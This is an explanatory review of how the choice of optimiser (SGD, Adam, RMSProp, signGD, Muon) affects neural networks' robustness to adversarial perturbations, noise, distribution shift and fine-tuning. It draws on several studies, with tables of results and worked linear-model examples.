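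## Attacks and distribution shift: networks trained with SGD and with Adam compared

Networks trained with SGD and with Adam often have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differ in accuracy on altered ones. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) found that networks trained with SGD were generally more robust across seven image data sets. Results are less consistent for distribution shift, where new inputs come from a different source than the training data.

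### Seven image data sets under attack

Ma and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp, which rescales gradients as Adam does but which they ran without momentum. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. On the other five data sets they trained a PreActResNet-18 (a residual convolutional network) without batch normalisation. Those five include Caltech101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet).

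The researchers trained each network for 200 epochs with no weight decay and no augmentation except random flips. They tried a wide range of step sizes for each optimiser and kept the network with the best accuracy on clean validation images. The chosen initial step sizes ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 for SGD and from 0.0002 to 0.001 for the adaptive methods. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks came from the paper that introduced AutoAttack, so gradient masking is less of a concern than with a few steps of PGD.

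The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with SGD before Adam:

| Data set | Clean images | ℓ2 attack (size) | ℓ∞ attack (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 99.1 | 66.3 / 54.7 (1.0) | 31.5 / 8.8 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 / 91.0 | 24.3 / 6.0 (0.5) | 22.3 / 5.3 (0.03) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 | 37.6 / 29.6 (0.2) | 21.3 / 13.9 (2/255) |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8 / 61.1 | 12.9 / 7.1 (0.2) | 5.6 / 2.5 (2/255) |
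| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 | 63.6 / 57.8 (0.2) | 49.8 / 47.5 (2/255) |
| Caltech101 | 70.8 / 72.3 | 47.0 / 44.5 (1.0) | 27.9 / 22.0 (2/255) |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 31.5 (1.0) | 14.3 / 6.2 (2/255) |

Networks trained with SGD did better than those trained with Adam under every attack listed here, although the gap sometimes disappeared or reversed at the mildest perturbations. Adam had slightly higher clean accuracy on six of the seven data sets.

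Random noise produced some of the largest gaps between optimisers. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, accuracy on Imagenette was 50.2% for SGD and 17.7% for Adam. Noise and attacks don't always rank optimisers the same way. On Caltech101, RMSProp had 33.2% accuracy and Adam 8.6% with the same noise, but under the ℓ2 attack of size 1.0, RMSProp had 11.3% and Adam 44.5%. Accuracy under noise depends on the network's typical slope over many directions, while accuracy under attack depends on the slope in the steepest direction the attack can find.

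Momentum doesn't explain the difference in robustness between SGD and Adam. Adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD left its robust accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and raised it on Imagenette. Networks with batch normalisation were generally less robust, but those trained with SGD were still usually more robust than those trained with Adam. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 attack of size 0.2, for example, robust accuracy was 27.9% with SGD and 16.0% with Adam.

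Ma and colleagues also trained networks to recognise spoken words. All the networks had about 85% clean accuracy, and a small ℓ2 attack reduced this to 70.0% for SGD and 60.7% for Adam. This result is weaker evidence because all three optimisers started with a step size of 0.1, which is normal for SGD but very large for Adam.

### Frequencies that barely affect accuracy

Ma and colleagues explain the gap by what they call irrelevant frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform to remove some frequencies from the training images, dropping the weakest in each image in one version and the highest in another. Networks trained on these images still classified the original test images well, even when more than half of the frequencies had been removed.

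They then tested networks trained on unfiltered images by adding Gaussian noise to the test images in one of ten frequency bands. Each band contained the same number of frequencies, so the noise had the same typical length in each. Noise in the lowest band hurt all networks about equally. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on the SGD networks quickly faded, while networks trained with Adam and RMSProp remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, noise in the middle-to-high bands caused the largest losses.

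The unfiltered training images still have some high-frequency content, so the training data does vary in these directions, though only slightly. The test also can't distinguish useless weights that Adam has built up from weights that detect something useful. A frequency can be predictive even if the network doesn't need it, because other frequencies may carry the same information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed with filtered CIFAR-10 images that a normally trained network can rely on frequencies it could have learned to do without.

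### A linear model with one empty frequency

To show how signGD can build weight in a direction without data, Ma and colleagues analyse a linear model with three inputs, which we can think of as three neighbouring pixels. Three perpendicular directions describe any input:

- the average, along (1, 1, 1)/√3,
- the slope, along (1, 0, −1)/√2,
- the curvature, along (1, −2, 1)/√6.

In the data the curvature is always zero, so the middle pixel's value is halfway between those of its neighbours. The average and the slope vary independently, with variances of 0.01 and 0.0025. The target is 5 times the average component plus 10 times the slope component, and the model trains on squared error with a step size of 0.01. The starting weights along the three directions are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02.

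Gradient descent treats the directions separately. Each step multiplies the error in the average weight by 0.9999 and the error in the slope weight by 0.999975. The curvature weight has zero gradient, so it stays at 0.02. Reducing the slope error to 1% of its initial value takes about 184,000 steps.

SignGD works on the pixels. Let e₀ and e₁ be the errors in the average and slope weights, and define

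A = 0.01e₀/√3 and B = 0.0025e₁/√2.

The gradients on the three pixel weights are then A + B, A and A − B. At the start A is −0.029 and B is −0.018, so all three gradients are negative. SignGD raises all three weights by the same amount, which changes only the average weight.

After 112 steps A has become smaller in size than B, and the gradient on the third pixel turns positive. Each step now adds 0.01 to the first two weights and subtracts 0.01 from the third. This step is not in the plane of the data. It changes the curvature weight by

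0.01 × (1 − 2 − 1)/√6 ≈ −0.008.

The average weight takes another 528 steps to reach its target, and by then the curvature weight has gone from 0.02 to about −4.3. After that, A changes sign at every step, so further changes to the curvature weight cancel. The slope weight reaches its target about 180 steps later. The curvature weight stays near −4.3 because the data give no gradient that would bring it back.

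Both methods fit the data, and signGD fits it about 200 times faster. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, Adam also built up a curvature weight until the average weight began to oscillate.

For a linear model that fits the data exactly, the worst-case loss under an ℓ2 perturbation of size r is ½r²‖w‖². The squared norm ‖w‖² is 125 for gradient descent and about 143 for signGD, a ratio of 1.15, which agrees with the simulation. If we classified inputs by the sign of the output, an input with output 1 would be 0.089 from gradient descent's boundary and 0.084 from signGD's in the steepest direction. Along the curvature direction alone, the distances would be 50 and 0.23. The optimiser greatly changes the distance in this empty direction but has little effect on an unrestricted attack, because the weights that the task needs are already large.

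Ma and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is always the more robust method in this model, but their conclusion depends on small starting weights. SignGD moves the curvature weight by about −4.3 wherever it starts. If the weight started at 4, gradient descent would leave it there and signGD would bring it to −0.3, making signGD's solution more robust.

An earlier paper, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), reached a similar conclusion using the data that Wilson and colleagues constructed, in which each training example has unique features. It proves that SGD's solution is more robust than the adaptive one to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. For the earlier case with 60 positive and 40 negative examples, we calculate that the distance from the training points to the boundary is 1.02 for SGD and 0.25 for the adaptive methods in ℓ2, and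 0.26 for SGD and 0.015 for the adaptive methods in ℓ∞. The adaptive solution puts weights of equal size on 263 features, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

### From weight norms to deep networks

The link between weight norm and robustness is exact for the linear model but not for deep networks. For deep networks, Ma and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. They bound it from above by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. This bound was lowest for SGD on all seven data sets. On MNIST, it was 3.8 for SGD and 5.8 for Adam.

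The size of the difference between the Lipschitz bounds does not predict the size of the robustness gap. On CIFAR-100 the bounds were only 4% apart, at 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, but accuracy averaged over the perturbations was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam. The bound is a product of layer constants, which can be far above the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Scaling up the last layer also raises the constant without moving the decision boundary, so a fair comparison would divide the outputs by the constant.

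### Distribution shift after equal accuracy on familiar data

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma et al., 2022) compared optimizers under distribution shift after a broad search over training settings. Among networks with the same accuracy on data like the training data, those trained with SGD-type methods did better on the shifted data in 11 of 12 tasks. The results were similar for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation, which tries to learn predictors that work equally well across several sources of data.

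Comparing networks with equal accuracy on familiar data shows which optimiser loses less accuracy under the shift, but not which one gives the best final accuracy. Suppose Adam's best network reaches 92% on familiar data and 80% on shifted data, while SGD's best reaches 90% and 79%. Someone choosing between the two would prefer Adam. But if Adam's networks with 90% on familiar data reach only 77% on shifted data, SGD does better in the matched comparison.

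Naganuma and colleagues relate their result to theoretical work in which Adam tends to fit noise in the training data. Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with Adam ahead of SGD, on data with misleading features, though they tuned the two optimisers unequally in some comparisons. Both findings can be right, because the better optimiser may depend on whether the shift makes the simple features or the complex ones unreliable.

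### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the optimiser used for fine-tuning determines only part of the result. Ma and colleagues took a vision transformer that others had pretrained with Adam, kept its features fixed and trained only the final classifier on Imagenette. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 hardly depended on the optimiser used to train the classifier. It was 6.2% with SGD, 5.1% with Adam and 5.0% with RMSProp.

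AdamW can do better than SGD when the whole network is trained. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar et al., 2022) reports this result for modern vision models, especially under distribution shift. The gap was large when gradients were much larger on the first layer, the embedding layer that converts image patches into the network's internal representation, than on other layers. With this layer frozen, SGD did about as well as AdamW or slightly better. Apparently, SGD's single step size had been too large for the embedding layer or too small for the rest, a problem AdamW avoids through rescaling.

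*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), also by Kumar and others, shows that gradient descent changes pretrained features only along directions present in the fine-tuning data, just as it leaves random starting weights unchanged in directions without data. But here the unchanged part contains what the network learned in pretraining, so preserving it can be useful. Problems arise when the rest of the network changes and no longer fits that part.

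One example is a linear network with one hidden unit, whose output is u(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The pretrained weights w are (1, 1), and the correct output on the new task is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature is already ideal, so training only needs to set u to 1. Suppose the fine-tuning data vary only along x₁, and u starts at 0.1.

If we train u alone, it reaches 1 and the network is correct on every input. If we train all the parameters by gradient descent with small steps, training stops when uw₁ = 1, at u = 0.79 and w₁ = 1.27. This changes the feature only along the first direction. Since w₂ is still 1, the network outputs 0.79 on the input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1. SignGD raises u and w₁ at the same rate and ends at u = 0.65 and w₁ = 1.55, so the network outputs only 0.65 on (0, 1).

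Which of the two methods disturbs the features more depends on which weight has the larger gradient. In this example it is the output weight, so gradient descent mostly trains that weight and disturbs the feature less. In the models with large gradients on the embedding layer, SGD disturbs the early features more. Training the final classifier first and then the whole network reduces this disturbance for either optimiser, because the gradients are small by the time the features start to change.

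### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared optimisers by pretraining a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, for 300 epochs, both on ImageNet. They tuned the step size and its schedule separately for each optimiser. They tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths.

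Muon had the highest average accuracy on both networks, though on the ResNet-18 it was slightly behind SGD for blur and digital corruptions. SGD averaged higher than Adam on the ResNet-18 but lower on the transformer. The ResNet-18 result agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding, but the transformer result shows that SGD's advantage over Adam isn't general.

They also trained GPT-2 language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters, using only Adam and Muon because SGD trains such models poorly. They then inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped characters in the test text. The models trained with Muon had lower perplexity than those trained with Adam for every type of error.

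The study matched training budgets but not accuracy on clean data. Some of Muon's lead may therefore come from training a better network overall, and a comparison like that of Naganuma and colleagues could give a different ranking.

Ruan and colleagues connect the robustness to logit margins, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. In the last layer of the transformer, the average margin on corrupted images was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the hidden values are spread, averaged 6.9 across layers for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. It does not explain the whole ranking, since Adam had the lowest effective rank but was more robust than SGD on this network, and its features also transferred better to new tasks.

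Their theory covers a linear classifier with many classes arranged in groups, such as dog breeds within the group of dogs. Each class has one input, made of a component shared by its group (strength a) and a component of its own (strength b, at least as large as a). They prove that with many groups and classes, Muon has a larger average logit margin than signGD at the same loss. Muon also has a larger margin than gradient descent unless the loss is extremely small.

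For 100 groups of 100 classes with a = b = 1, signGD makes the score gap to classes in other groups twice as large as the gap to classes in the same group, while Muon makes it only 1.09 times as large. With 9,900 competing classes in other groups and 99 in the same group, signGD lowers the loss mostly by separating groups. When the loss reaches 0.1, the gap to classes in the same group is about 6.9 under signGD and 10.5 under Muon.

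In this model, though, a larger score gap between two classes in the same group doesn't mean a more distant boundary. The distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. It is b/√2, or 0.71, under signGD, Muon and gradient descent. That is half the distance between the two inputs, the farthest a boundary between them can be from both. Muon's larger margin therefore comes from larger scores, not from a different boundary between these classes.

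### Muon in adversarial training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared SGD, AdamW and Muon for training on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 they trained five networks for 100 epochs each, with attacks that used ten steps of PGD with an adaptive step size. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, after training against attacks of that kind, for the checkpoint that did best on a small validation set:

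| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 |

Muon was ahead on the two wide convolutional networks and SGD on the other three. AdamW's results on the transformers are close to the 10% expected from guessing, so those runs probably failed to train properly and are weak evidence about AdamW's implicit bias.

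The comparison also depends on which checkpoint is used. When Yan and colleagues trained the WideResNet-34-20 against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, Muon's best checkpoint classified 39.2% of images correctly under all the attacks tested, but its last checkpoint classified only 11.1% correctly. SGD's accuracy fell from 36.5% at the best checkpoint to 33.3% at the last.

On ImageNet, SGD had a clear lead. Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 validation images:

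| Best checkpoint | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.0% | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| Under ℓ∞ attack | 22.2% | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Under every attack tested | 20.2% | 2.5% | 16.2% |

SGD started from a step size of 1.0 and the other two from 0.0001. Yan and colleagues think Muon is more sensitive to its settings at this scale, and they do not regard the result as final. Muon's lower clean accuracy fits this explanation, because a network that hasn't learned the task well will also do badly under attack. The ImageNet percentages are hard to compare with those in other studies because the paper appears to misprint the attack sizes.

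The paper's theoretical argument concerns the spectral norm of the weight matrices. Each Muon update has a spectral norm of about 1 before the step size multiplies it. With weight decay λ, the norm of a matrix W therefore satisfies

‖W‖ ≤ max(initial norm, about 1/λ).

The study sets λ to 0.0005, which makes this limit about 2,000 per matrix. A bound for the whole network is the product of its layers' limits. Yan and colleagues accept that the limit is not a useful guarantee of robustness, but offer it as a reason why Muon's weights might grow less abruptly than AdamW's.

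Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) did better than Muon on the WideResNet-34-10 trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. SAM calculates each gradient after moving the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss. It reached 40.6% accuracy under all attacks, compared with 37.9% for Muon and 37.7% for SGD. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, and in one timed run it took about 12% longer than Muon.

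### Which differences survive tuning, and in which directions

The evidence that SGD gives better robustness to attacks than Adam is strongest for convolutional networks trained from scratch. Ma and colleagues tuned the step size for each optimiser, and the difference mostly held with momentum and with batch normalisation. But they chose the step sizes by clean accuracy, so another step size might have given Adam almost the same accuracy and better robustness. They also trained without weight decay, which is usually used in practice. For distribution shift, Naganuma and colleagues found that SGD still had an advantage after a broad hyperparameter search, but Ruan and colleagues found that tuning each optimiser separately did not make SGD better than Adam on a vision transformer.

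SGD's lead over Muon on ImageNet has not passed this test. The CIFAR-10 comparison has a similar weakness. Its set-up lists a single starting step size of 1.0 for convolutional networks and 0.001 for transformers, with an exception for AdamW on ViT-L. The same step size can change the weights by very different amounts under the three update rules. At 1.0, AdamW could move every weight by about 1 per step.

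Of these studies, only the one by Ma and colleagues tested trained networks separately in low-variance directions, using band-limited noise. ImageNet-C includes corruptions that add high-frequency noise, but they also change the image in other ways. Adversarial training is poorly suited to studying data-free directions because the attacked images used for training vary in those directions.

None of the studies measured the distance to the boundary in strictly data-free directions of a trained deep network. The MNIST networks of Ma and colleagues would be a good place to start. In corners that are black in every image, the convolutional layers produce constant values, often small but not zero. The next layer has separate weights for each position, and Adam can change the ones attached to small constants much faster than SGD can. If an attacker brightens the corners, the values change, and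 these weights affect how much the output changes. This could contribute to the large gap between SGD and Adam under the ℓ∞ attack on MNIST. Restricting the attack to pixels that are black in every training image would show whether it does.
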